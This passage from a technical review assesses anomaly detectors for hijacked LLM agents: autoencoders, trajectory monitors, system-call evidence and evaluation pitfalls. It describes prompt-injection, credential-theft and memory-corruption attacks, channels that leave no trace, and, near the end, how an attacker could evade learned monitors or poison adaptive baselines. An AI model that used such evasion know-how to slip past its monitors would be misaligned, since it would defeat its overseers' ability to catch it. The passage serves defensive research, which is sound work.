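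Solomon and colleagues also tried joining the execution and text features and compressing them with a single autoencoder. On the poisoned database, this raised accuracy from 0.477 to 0.719, about the same as the text detector alone. It also improved detection of the planted web page, where F1 reached 0.982, but accuracy on made-up answers fell from 0.765 to 0.677.

The results changed again when Solomon and colleagues ran the agents on a different model, o3-mini. The combined detector's accuracy was 0.730 on the poisoned database and fell to 0.605 on made-up answers. They suggest that o3-mini's shorter logs gave the detector less text to work with, which agrees with the prediction that short sessions are easy to reconstruct. But shorter logs did not always make detection harder, since the execution detector's accuracy on bias rose from 0.586 to 0.805. Changing the model behind an agent will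 probably change which problems the detector is good at detecting.

To reduce false alarms, Solomon and colleagues passed the flagged logs to a language model that classified the failure or labelled the log benign. This cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. If the same reduction applied to the combined detector, its average rate would fall from 26.7% to about 11%. In a separate test the classifier correctly labelled 95% of benign logs, so the normal sessions that the autoencoders flag may also be harder for a language model to classify. The classifier mislabelled most of the poisoned-database and web-page attacks. Detection suffers only when it labels an attack benign, because that cancels the alarm.

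### Checking the steps against the task

The detector that Advani built, Trajectory Guard, adds something that the other two lack, which is a comparison between the agent's steps and the user's request. One part is a recurrent autoencoder. It reads an embedding of each step, compresses the sequence to 128 numbers with a GRU and reconstructs the steps. The other part turns an embedding of the task into a vector of the same length. Training minimises

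L = max(0, d(t, s) − d(t, s′) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where t is the vector for a task, s is the vector for the steps that belong to it, s′ is the vector for the steps of some other task, and d is the distance between two vectors. The first term is a contrastive loss. It falls to zero once the right steps are closer to the task than the wrong ones by at least 1. The wrong steps come from other normal sessions, so this is a way to make artificial anomalies without needing any attacks.

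The training data were 5,752 normal sequences from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. To make anomalies for validation and testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert between one and three invalid steps into other normal sequences. On a validation set in which half the sequences were anomalous, the two parts of the loss contributed as follows:

| Training loss | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.75 |
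| Contrast only | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.92 |

A detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 on this set, for an F1 of 0.67. Reconstruction alone was therefore only modestly better than flagging everything.

This fits the prediction that an autoencoder will reconstruct familiar steps even when they are in the wrong place. In one of Advani's examples, a telecoms customer wants to check roaming charges, upgrade a phone and move a business number. The altered version adds a search for new applications to download. This step is harmless in itself and could belong to many other sessions, but it is unrelated to the request. An autoencoder that never sees the request can detect the added step only if such steps rarely occur together in the training data.

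On the main test set, the full detector had an F1 of 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. Its precision and recall imply false positive rates of about 9% and 4%. Advani also ran standard detectors on averaged embeddings. The best of these had an F1 of 0.69 on Galileo and AgentAlign combined, and the isolation forest had an F1 of 0.53. The isolation forest's precision was 43%, which is no better than picking sequences at random, since about 46% of the test sequences were anomalous.

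F1 fell from 0.96 on sequences of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 on sequences of 11 or more, which Advani attributes to the fixed size of the bottleneck. Precision also dropped on the longer sequences, which is consistent with that explanation, since precision would drop if more normal sequences raised false alarms.

Differences in length may also have made the test easier, because inserting steps makes a sequence longer. In Advani's two printed examples, the anomalous versions grow from four steps to six and from two to four, so the detector could have separated some of the pairs by length alone. It would be fairer to replace steps instead of adding them, or at least to report how well length alone separates the two groups.

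### Thresholds chosen with the answers at hand

Solomon and colleagues trained their detector only on normal sessions, as did Advani, but both chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set that contained labelled anomalies. A defender waiting for an unknown attack has no such examples and would have to set the threshold from normal sessions, as in *AegisUI*.

The choice of threshold also depends on how common anomalies are in the validation set. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of attacks and flags 40% of normal sessions, while a higher one catches 60% and flags 5%. If half the sessions are attacks, the F1 scores are 0.78 and 0.73, so the lower threshold scores better. If 1% are attacks, the F1 scores are 0.04 and 0.18, so the higher one does. Validation sets that were half anomalous probably led Solomon and colleagues to choose thresholds that were too low, which would help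 explain their detectors' high false positive rates. They give no AUROC, so we can't tell how many attacks the same detectors would catch if they flagged only 5% of normal sessions.

A high F1 can also make a detector look better than it is. Half the sessions in Solomon and colleagues' test sets were anomalous, so flagging every session would give an F1 of 0.67. Their combined detector scored lower than that on both bias (0.661) and the poisoned database (0.536).

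Advani's external tests have a different weakness, the lack of any normal sessions. The detector flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous sequences from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failure logs from another collection, Who&When. The logs came from agents and tools that the detector had not trained on, and an autoencoder may have high errors on such logs whether or not anything went wrong. If the detector would also have flagged 86% of normal RAS-Eval sessions, its result there would be no better than chance.

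These problems are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including Advani's. In test sets that contained normal data as well as attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the eleven reported no test on data from a second source.

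Abbasi and colleagues then ran such a test. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and applied them to AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of agents that read planted instructions. Every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. When they trained the same kinds of detector on part of AgentDojo instead, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.996. The result doesn't apply directly to autoencoders, because none of the five detectors was an autoencoder and all of them learned from labelled attacks, but it is a good reason to distrust a score from a single benchmark.

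Accidental patterns in the data explain part of the gap. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the benign ones. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions but fewer than 5% of attacked ones. An autoencoder could also benefit from such patterns, because wording that is absent from normal sessions can raise its reconstruction error. The attacks in all three autoencoder studies were largely synthetic, so the same concern applies to those studies.

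The comparisons with language-model judges are also out of date, because newer models have replaced judges such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Abbasi and colleagues gave a published monitoring prompt to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which flagged 88% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 4% of benign ones. In tests by Solomon and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge flagged an average of 40% of benign sessions. The two sets of sessions differ, but autoencoders probably now have a smaller accuracy advantage over judges than the older comparisons suggest. Their advantage in speed and cost is more likely to have lasted.

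### When the agent changes

A detector that learns normal behaviour should raise alarms when an operator changes what is normal. Solomon and colleagues tested this on the trip planner. They first reworded one agent's description without changing its meaning, and the false positive rate rose only from 25% to 27%. Then they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather. The detector still caught every attack, but it also flagged 89% of normal sessions.

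Abbasi and colleagues found a similar effect when they hid the names of tools from a recurrent classifier. It flagged 4.5% of benign sessions when all the names were visible and 74% when none were. They traced much of the problem to an input for "unknown tool" that the classifier had never seen in training. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the false positive rate at 7% or below. An autoencoder with one-hot tool positions could be trained the same way, but this would make it less sensitive to unfamiliar tools, some of which may belong to an attacker.

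Changing an agent's language model can disrupt a monitor as much as adding a tool. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors on healthy runs to predict each step from the ones before it, and used the prediction error, a close relative of reconstruction error, as a score. A monitor fitted to agents running on Qwen 2.5 had an AUROC of 0.527 on agents running on Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

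Solomon and colleagues' autoencoders take about an hour to retrain on an ordinary processor. It is harder to collect enough normal sessions after every change and to make sure that they are normal.

### Newer trials

Some newer detectors don't use reconstruction. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, fine-tunes a language model on labelled examples. But reconstruction methods still appear as baselines. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors trained on the same normal runs. Each detector takes a session as input, represented as a graph in which the points are steps and the lines show how one step depends on another.

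One of the baselines, *GUARDIAN* (2025), compresses such a graph and reconstructs the content of its points and the connections between them. Another, F-GAE, is apparently also a graph autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues' detector stores 150 typical positions of normal sessions in a learned space and measures the distance from a new session to the nearest stored position, without reconstructing anything.

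| Detector | Recall on Agent-SafetyBench | Recall on AgentErrorBench | Recall on ATBench | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GUARDIAN* | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0.2% |
| F-GAE | 99% | 99% | 84% | 2.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 83% | 0.9% |

These false positive rates are far lower than those in the earlier studies, but the normal sessions came from one collection, covering simulated households, science tasks and online shopping, while the anomalous ones came from three others. A detector could therefore do well by recognising which collection a session came from. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing text and adjusting for graph size in some of the baselines, but other differences may remain. Perfect recall on AgentErrorBench makes it more plausible that the detector relied on such differences, because the benchmark includes errors as subtle as misjudging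 a cause.

GUARDIAN's drop from 100% to 18% shows how much a result can depend on the choice of anomalies. GUARDIAN flagged almost no normal sessions, so its threshold may have been strict, and a looser one would have caught more. Even so, an operator who had tested it only on the first two sets would have expected it to catch every anomaly.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced their 150 typical positions with a single one, and recall fell by about a third. This supports the argument that agents with several kinds of normal work need more than one reference point, although their score was a distance rather than a reconstruction error.

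Dubey's study also tested monitors on failures that nobody had planted. With the model's randomness turned up, 11 of 30 runs failed. Seven stopped without finishing the task, three contained made-up figures, and one mixed in material from an unsuitable source. The monitors caught one of the three runs with made-up figures, and their AUROC on the whole set was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than chance. Eleven failures are too few for a firm conclusion, and none was an attack. But the same family of monitors did much better on planted failures, so results on synthetic attacks may overstate how well the monitors would detect real ones.

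Dubey also shows that a monitor with a respectable AUROC can be useless as an alarm. On 1,882 sessions from another project, the main monitor had an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures. The monitor adds up evidence over several steps, but 61% of the failed sessions ended within three steps of the first error. On ATBench, the monitor caught 51% of the cases in which an agent used more access than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. The execution detector in Solomon and colleagues' work likewise detected extra activity much more reliably than false content.

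None of these studies tested the theory's clearest prediction, that a large increase in normal work can go undetected if it keeps its usual proportions. The attack that wasted time and tokens came closest, but it also caused formatting failures, which changed the proportions. An operator could run this test without attack data by multiplying the counts in normal sessions by 10 or 50 and checking whether the reconstruction error crosses the threshold.

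## What must the log record for an unfamiliar attack to show?

Some of the attacks these detectors missed, such as the poisoned database, left few traces in the data, so a better network could have done little to detect them. A simple inequality expresses this limit exactly, and it applies to every detector, even one trained on the same attack.

### A limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution of recorded features in normal sessions, and Q their distribution in attacked sessions. For any set A of possible records, P(A) is the share of normal sessions whose record falls in A, and Q(A) is the same share for attacked sessions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between these shares that any set can produce:

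d = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σₓ |q(x) − p(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible records x, with probabilities p(x) and q(x). The distance is 0 if both kinds of session produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of records. If A is that set, the true positive rate is Q(A) and the false positive rate is P(A), so

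true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ d

With a distance of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can therefore catch at most 21% of attacks. Usually it catches fewer. Suppose the log records only how many emails an agent sent:

| Emails sent | Normal sessions | Attacked sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 or more | 10% | 20% |

The distance is ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. But no row is more than twice as common among attacked sessions as among normal ones, so a detector that flags 1% of normal sessions catches at most 2% of attacks. It could catch close to 21% only if about a fifth of the attacked sessions produced records that normal sessions never produce. That could happen if the log also held the recipients' addresses and a fifth of the attacks sent email outside the company, which normal sessions never did.

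The same inequality limits the AUROC to ½ + d − d²/2, because the true positive rate can't be more than d above the false positive rate. When d is 0.2, the limit is 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires d to be at least 0.55. But a low AUROC doesn't prove that the log holds little information, because the detector may have made poor use of it.

The limit applies to an autoencoder because "reconstruction error above the threshold" is one way of choosing A. Converting a log to numbers never increases the distance d, and recording an extra field never reduces it. Nobody can calculate d for an unseen attack, and an attacker who adapts will try to make it small, but experiments with known attacks give some idea of which records tend to differ.

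### The content of tool calls

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak compared two ways of describing the same tool calls. The main data came from RAS-Eval, with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions on 80 tasks such as managing a calendar or searching a database. The attacks altered the calls' arguments, the tools' responses or both.

The metadata for each call was the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments, a number that changes when the arguments change but carries none of their meaning. The content features were two 384-number text embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. A graph neural network, which treats calls as points and passes information along the links between them, had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content.

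The choice of model mattered less. With content features, three graph networks, a network that ignored the links, and the far simpler logistic regression all scored between 0.891 and 0.917. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.975. Zavrak concludes that most of the signal is in the text, which makes sense for attacks that rarely change the agent's choice of tools.

Content helps less if the attack changes only a little of it. In one run, the graph network caught 87% of sessions in which both arguments and responses had changed, and 82% of those in which only the responses had changed. It caught 37% of those in which only the arguments had changed, though there were just 57 of these. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes an embedding, and paths and numbers also vary between normal sessions. On ATBench, where half the sessions have at most two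 or three calls and the attacks are subtler, the same type of network had an AUROC of only 0.762.

### Why test tasks must be new

These scores come from tests in which no task appeared in both the training and the test data. When Zavrak instead divided the sessions at random, the AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content.

The random division let the detector recognise tasks instead of attacks. Suppose one task has 95 attacked and 5 normal sessions, and another has 5 attacked and 95 normal ones. A classifier that learns only to score every session from the first task higher has an AUROC of 0.95. On a new task it would do no better than chance. Tool names are enough to identify many tasks, which explains why the metadata score rose so much.

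Runs of the same task resemble one another. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran a coding agent three times on each of 77 tasks, with three different language models. They compared the runs by the programs the agent started, the files it used and the network hosts it contacted. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of one task were more alike than a set of three that included a run of another task.

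An autoencoder trained on normal sessions has no labels, so it can't memorise which tasks came under attack. But if the training and test sets share tasks, the normal test sessions will resemble the training sessions more closely than future sessions would, and the test will understate the false positive rate. Taking the attacked sessions, but not the normal ones, from unfamiliar tasks is the opposite mistake, and may have inflated the results of *Skynet*.

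### How much carries over to an autoencoder?

All the detectors for which Zavrak reports results were trained on labelled attacks. The poor result with metadata probably applies to reconstruction-based detection too. If a network trained on thousands of attacks learns little from tool names and response lengths, an autoencoder trained on none is unlikely to learn more.

The good results with content transfer less well to autoencoders. A classifier trained on labels learns which of the 768 numbers per call change under attack, so it can ignore the others. An autoencoder's reconstruction error adds up the discrepancies in all of them, and most of the variation in an embedding presumably reflects the subject of the task. That variation could easily hide a small change in one argument.

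One experiment gives indirect evidence. Zavrak pre-trained a network to match two altered copies of the same normal session, then fine-tuned it with labels. With all the labels, its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.944 for a network without pre-training. With a tenth of the labels, the scores were 0.686 and 0.800. Pre-training on normal sessions therefore did not help the network recognise attacks. An autoencoder learns by reconstructing sessions instead of matching copies, though, so it might learn something more useful.

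The content scores may also be too high. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but every attack targeted the same one, GLM-4-Flash. A classifier could have scored well partly by recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak found no sign that metadata identified the model but could not rule this out for text.

### Records from the operating system

Even a complete transcript leaves out much of what an agent does. When an agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. In one ordinary run that Bühler and colleagues describe, a single action in the transcript made 35 connections to a bibliographic service to look up seven titles. A script that quietly copied credentials to another computer would also appear as one command.

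System calls fill this gap, because every program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, built the Agent Cross-Layer Evidence corpus to compare the two kinds of record. It has 4,047 sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment, so that researchers could match every system call to the right session. For each session they kept the list of available tools, the transcript and a trace averaging about 3,500 system-call events.

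They turned the application records into 29 numbers and the system calls into 57. These numbers are mostly counts, lengths and ratios, such as the number of programs started or distinct addresses contacted, and don't include the file names or addresses themselves.

King and colleagues grouped the attacks into seven families, including credential theft, resource exhaustion and prompt injection. They trained each detector on six families and tested it on the seventh. They also excluded from training any normal sessions that used the same tools as the held-out attacks, so the detectors could not rely on recognising a tool. The table gives the average AUROC of four detectors, first when training included every family and then on held-out families.

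| Detector | Known: application | Known: system calls | Known: both | Held out: application | Held out: system calls | Held out: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.988 | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.986 | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.847 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

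TabPFN is a neural network pre-trained to classify rows of a table. The Qwen judge is a general language model that received 14 labelled examples in its prompt. The Qwen judge and the fine-tuned Llama both take text summaries as input instead of the 86 numbers.

XGBoost with both kinds of record scores almost perfectly on known attack families, but only 0.850 on new ones. With application records alone, its score falls from 0.922 on known families to 0.703 on new ones. The Qwen judge's score hardly changes, presumably because it learned little from particular attacks.

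All four detectors performed better on held-out attack families with system calls than with application records. Combining the two helped three detectors but reduced Llama's AUROC from 0.922 to 0.791. Extra records cannot reduce the distance between normal and attacked sessions, so the loss must come from how the model used them. An autoencoder could have a similar problem, because every feature that varies a lot in normal work increases its error on normal sessions.

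The labels may favour system calls somewhat. A session counted as attacked only if a rule confirmed that the attack took effect, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that rule used only system calls. King and colleagues checked for this bias by scoring only the 239 attacked sessions in which the evidence appeared in the application records. System calls still gave higher scores on held-out families for TabPFN and the fine-tuned language models.

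### Which record shows which attack?

Results differ greatly between kinds of attack, which the overall average does not show. Each figure is an average over ten detectors trained on examples of every kind, so the figures show where the evidence is rather than how well a detector would recognize an unfamiliar attack.

| Kind of attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
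| Leaking secrets through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Injection through retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering which tools the agent prefers | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

When a tool secretly copies credentials into a log file, neither the reading nor the writing appears in the transcript, but both require system calls. An injected reference in a retrieved document changes what the agent writes but has little effect on which programs and files are involved. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect therefore needs both the transcript and a record of system calls.

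King and colleagues list three classes of attack that leave no trace in either one: altering what a tool returns, signalling through the timing of calls, and hiding messages in blank space. Whether altered responses leave a trace seems to depend on the features. King and colleagues' numbers describe the length and form of a response but not its meaning. Zavrak used embeddings that do reflect meaning, and a classifier using them caught most sessions in which only the responses had changed.

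### The typical attack looks typical

The median attacked session in the corpus matched the median normal session in most respects. The table lists values for normal sessions first, then values for attacked ones.

| Count per session | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs started | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| File-open calls | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |
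| External addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |

King and colleagues report seven such counts, and normal and attacked sessions differ only in the tails. An operator who wants 1% false alarms from a single count must set the limit at the 99th percentile of normal sessions, for example at 63 programs. For all seven counts, the 90th percentile of attacked sessions is below that limit, so each count on its own would catch fewer than one attack in ten.

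Detectors can do better by combining counts, as XGBoost's 0.750 shows. An autoencoder also models combinations, but if most attacked sessions are within the ordinary range on every count, their reconstruction error depends entirely on unusual proportions between counts. These have to stand out from the variation in proportions between normal sessions. An autoencoder could also miss the few sessions with tens of thousands of program starts, because a ReLU network can reconstruct enormous values that keep their usual proportions. An upper limit on each count would catch those sessions, so it makes sense to run such limits alongside the autoencoder.

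Recording names in the log can help distinguish sessions that look the same by counts alone. Bühler and colleagues wrote fixed rules about system calls, covering actions such as reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's workspace and contacting unapproved hosts. Their rules flagged four of five categories of attack and raised no alerts in 50 benign runs. To catch many attacks at a low false positive rate, a detector needs to see actions that normal sessions almost never take.

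Fixed rules cover only what someone thought to forbid, but an autoencoder can take the facts those rules check as features. If no training session opened a private key, the feature that records this has a standard deviation of zero and can't be scaled by dividing by it. Some software drops such constant features automatically, but the designer should keep them and choose a scale by hand.

### A detector that saw only normal sessions

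One detector in the study by King and colleagues, an LSTM, learned from normal sessions alone to predict the next system call. It scored new sessions by how unexpected their calls were. Its AUROC averaged 0.517 over the seven attack families, close to chance, and ranged from 0.383 for persistence attacks to 0.680 for attacks that made the agent write something it should not.

The lack of labels can't fully explain this poor result. Three other networks read the same raw stream of system calls and were trained on labelled attacks, but they scored only between 0.553 and 0.578. A language model fine-tuned on a short summary of each session reached 0.836. King and colleagues conclude that session totals hold most of the signal and that the exact order of system calls adds little.

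The result therefore counts against modelling raw system calls one by one, at least with a few thousand short sessions. It doesn't show how an autoencoder would do on the 86 session features. The study includes no autoencoder, isolation forest or nearest-neighbour detector trained on the normal sessions, but such a test would be easy to run once the corpus is public.

King and colleagues also tested their detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent program running a different language model. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.842 with both kinds of record, but TabPFN's fell to 0.662. They traced most of the fall to one feature, the number of temporary files. The original program created such files in every session, but the new one created none in 57% of sessions. An autoencoder trained on the first program might raise alarms about the second for the same reason.

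### When an attack and an update are the same operation

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied a case in which the distance can be zero. A self-hosted agent runs on its user's computer and keeps its memory, instructions and settings in files it is allowed to edit. An attacker who gains control of the agent's decisions can make it corrupt those files using its legitimate permissions. Saving a false memory can involve the same program, file, operation and number of bytes as saving a true one, so a detector that receives only those facts has to give both the same score.

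Some attacks of this type overlap less completely, so Chen and colleagues measured how well existing detectors work in practice. They trained the detectors on 176 normal runs covering coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance, then tested them on 55 attacked runs and 60 normal runs from 20 new scenarios. They did not use the 60 normal test runs to set any threshold.

| Detector | What raises an alarm | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged |
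|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | a sequence of six system calls not seen in training | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | an unusual graph of programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing, all work pooled | an unusual change in file size or time between writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Size and timing, by type of work | the same, compared with similar work only | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| AIDE | any change to the protected files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
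| Falco | a rule about changes to those files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |

The first four learned from normal runs. STIDE, a descendant of the look-up table that Forrest and colleagues built in 1996, caught every attack because it flagged nearly everything. It flagged 26 of the 28 normal runs that left the agent's own files alone. Its true and false positive rates differ by only about 3 percentage points. As expected, an agent's work varies too much for exact matching to work.

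AIDE failed differently because it detected file changes rather than attacks. It flagged all 32 normal runs that changed the agent's files and none of the 28 that didn't.

The detectors based on size and timing are the most similar to an autoencoder, since they measure how far a write is from normal writes. They raised far fewer false alarms, and comparing each run with similar work reduced these from 10 to 7. But they could score only 23 of the 55 attacks, because the other 32 left no write with a usable size. The better of the two detectors caught 20 of the 55, or 36%. Its false positive rate of 12% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27%, because the 60 normal runs cover only 20 scenarios.

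Chen and colleagues argue that the operating system recorded enough about who changed which file but left out the context of the decision. They suggest recording the role of each file, the agent's current task and whether the agent is in a phase when it should update its memory. A separate, trusted program could also handle all memory updates, so that any direct write by the agent would be abnormal. They did not test these ideas.

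### Familiar steps with the wrong content

When an agent follows a fixed routine, the order of its tool calls can help reveal an attack. *TraceAegis* learns the usual order from normal traces and splits the traces into short units, such as "look up the symptom, then recommend a department". A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. A new trace raises an alarm if it contains an unknown unit, or if its content doesn't meet the conditions for a known one.

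The tests used two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. Each had 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had a new sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence but the wrong content, for example when the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The ranges below cover five language models used as the checker.

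| Agent | New sequences missed (of 150) | Familiar sequences missed (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital departments | 7 to 10 | 1 to 13 |
| Purchase requests | 0 | 20 to 86 |

For purchase requests, the detector caught new sequences easily but had much more difficulty with familiar ones. The published precision and recall imply false positive rates from 1% to 36%, depending on the agent and the language model, so the choice of checker matters. The detector also found 132 of 140 abnormal sequences produced by a technology company's internal testers, but *TraceAegis* gives no false positive rate for that test.

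All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, but most agents have more freedom. Bühler and colleagues measured the similarity between repeated runs of the same task on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same programs, files and hosts in the same proportions. The average for one of their language models was 0.60. In one example, an agent used a download program 32 times in one run and not at all in two others, yet all three runs passed the task's tests. When an agent varies this much, a new sequence of calls is weak evidence of an attack.

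A recurrent autoencoder that receives only tool names should reconstruct new sequences poorly and familiar ones well, whatever their content. With text embeddings added, it can also detect a mismatch between a symptom and a department, such as back pain and psychiatry, but only if the bottleneck has learned how symptoms and departments relate. If the bottleneck is merely large enough to store both, the autoencoder will reconstruct the wrong pair accurately.

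### A test for attacks nobody has seen

None of these studies tests a detector quite as an operator waiting for a new attack would need. King and colleagues held out whole attack families, but nearly all their trained detectors had labels for the other families. Chen and colleagues kept their normal test runs away from the thresholds, but had few normal scenarios. A test of an autoencoder could combine their precautions:

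1. Divide the tasks before dividing the sessions. Use the normal sessions from one group of tasks for training, from another for setting the threshold and from a third for testing. The attacked sessions should use the same tasks, tools and language model as the normal test sessions, so that the attack is the only systematic difference.

2. Set aside whole families of attack. The designers can use some families when they choose the features and the bottleneck, and should not run the detector on the others until the design is final.

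3. Set the threshold on normal data alone, at the false positive rate that the operator can accept, and then report the rate on the normal test sessions as well. This takes many sessions. With 200 of them, a threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the two highest errors. Repeated runs of one task add less information than runs of new tasks, so the confidence interval should treat each task as a unit.

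4. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and several divisions of the tasks. In the tests by Zavrak, the AUROC of 0.640 with metadata had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three seeds, so a single run could have come out near 0.5 or near 0.75.

5. Report recall for each family separately, with the number of attacks. The graph network that caught 87%, 82% and 37% of three kinds of attack had an overall recall of 82%, because the kind it mostly missed made up only 9% of the test. Small families need caution too. The corpus of King and colleagues has 11 attacks that tamper with an audit log, and a detector that caught all 11 could still have a true recall as low as 76%, at 95% confidence.

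## Can an attacker evade the learned model of normal behaviour?

Testing on held-out attack families measures how well a detector catches attacks its designers did not foresee, but not how well it catches an attack tailored to evade it by someone who has studied it. Such evasion is possible in principle, and average test scores are a poor guide to the risk. But some attackers' goals require actions that the agent's normal work never includes.

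### Missed by chance or by design

Let F be the set of session records that would achieve a particular goal, such as stealing a customer list. An ordinary test estimates how often a record from F has a reconstruction error above the threshold τ when whoever picked the record ignored the detector. Against an attacker who knows the detector, the defender needs a much stronger condition:

min over x in F of E(x) > τ

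Suppose 99% of the ways to carry out the theft would raise an alarm. An attacker who picks one at random will almost certainly trigger it, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can search for one of the remaining 1%.

An autoencoder can rank most unfamiliar digits correctly, yet Bouman and Heskes searched a network of the same design and found an image that was not a digit but had a far lower reconstruction error than any normal digit. They warn that attackers could deliberately exploit regions where anomalies have such low error.

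In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) tested a plain autoencoder trained on images of one digit at a time. Its mean AUROC was 0.964 on ordinary test images and 0.051 on images with small changes computed to mislead the detector. The test is harsher than most real situations because they also altered normal images to look abnormal, which an attacker can rarely do to other people's sessions.

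### Does the goal give the attack away?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, advise defenders not to rely on keeping the detector secret. An attacker who can observe the same kind of normal data can learn roughly the same model. This applies to agents too, since anyone can run a widely sold agent on typical office tasks.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) argues, by contrast, that making an attack look normal is much harder outside the laboratory. Outsiders normally can't see a detector's scores or decisions, and they have to turn a change in the detector's input features into real network traffic that still does harm. An attacker who targets an agent by planting instructions in a web page also doesn't choose the agent's exact steps. That obstacle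 largely disappears if the instructions get the agent to run the attacker's own program.

Even an attacker who overcomes all this must choose a record from F. If every record in F includes something that normal sessions never contain, the defender has a chance to catch all of them. For example, an agent that only edits local documents never contacts outside computers in normal use, but it would have to contact one to send the documents to a stranger. An assistant that browses the web, sends email and runs scripts all day could send them using only ordinary actions. This constraint therefore protects narrow agents much better than general-purpose agents with broad permissions.

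*AgentDrift* (2026) introduces a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions and shows how much detection depends on the attacker's goal and how the attack is carried out. A deliberately crude detector used only six numbers per session, such as the number of steps and the number of outside recipients. Although nobody had tailored the attacks to this detector, it flagged only 23% of attacks with delayed execution and 8% of partial hijacks, compared with 88% of full hijacks. It also flagged 10.5% of benign sessions, so a partial hijack was slightly less likely to raise an alarm than ordinary work.

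*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Argus, a system that blocks operations inconsistent with the user's request. When an attack had to run commands or steal credentials, at least 73% of attempts failed on each of four language models. When the attack used ordinary file reads, searches or web requests, only 20% to 47% failed on three of the models. These figures count attacks that the language model refused as well as those that Argus blocked.

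An autoencoder can also erase a narrow agent's advantage, because it averages the error from a single outside connection with the errors of every other feature. A rule that forbids outside connections avoids this problem.

### When retraining absorbs the attack

Agents change, so operators have to update what counts as normal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes monitors that compare recent behaviour with an adaptive baseline, and cites evidence that they detect drift faster than fixed thresholds do. But an adaptive baseline can also come to include an attacker's behaviour. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) gives the example of someone manipulating an industrial control system's sensor readings so slowly that the system records them as normal and later trains on them.

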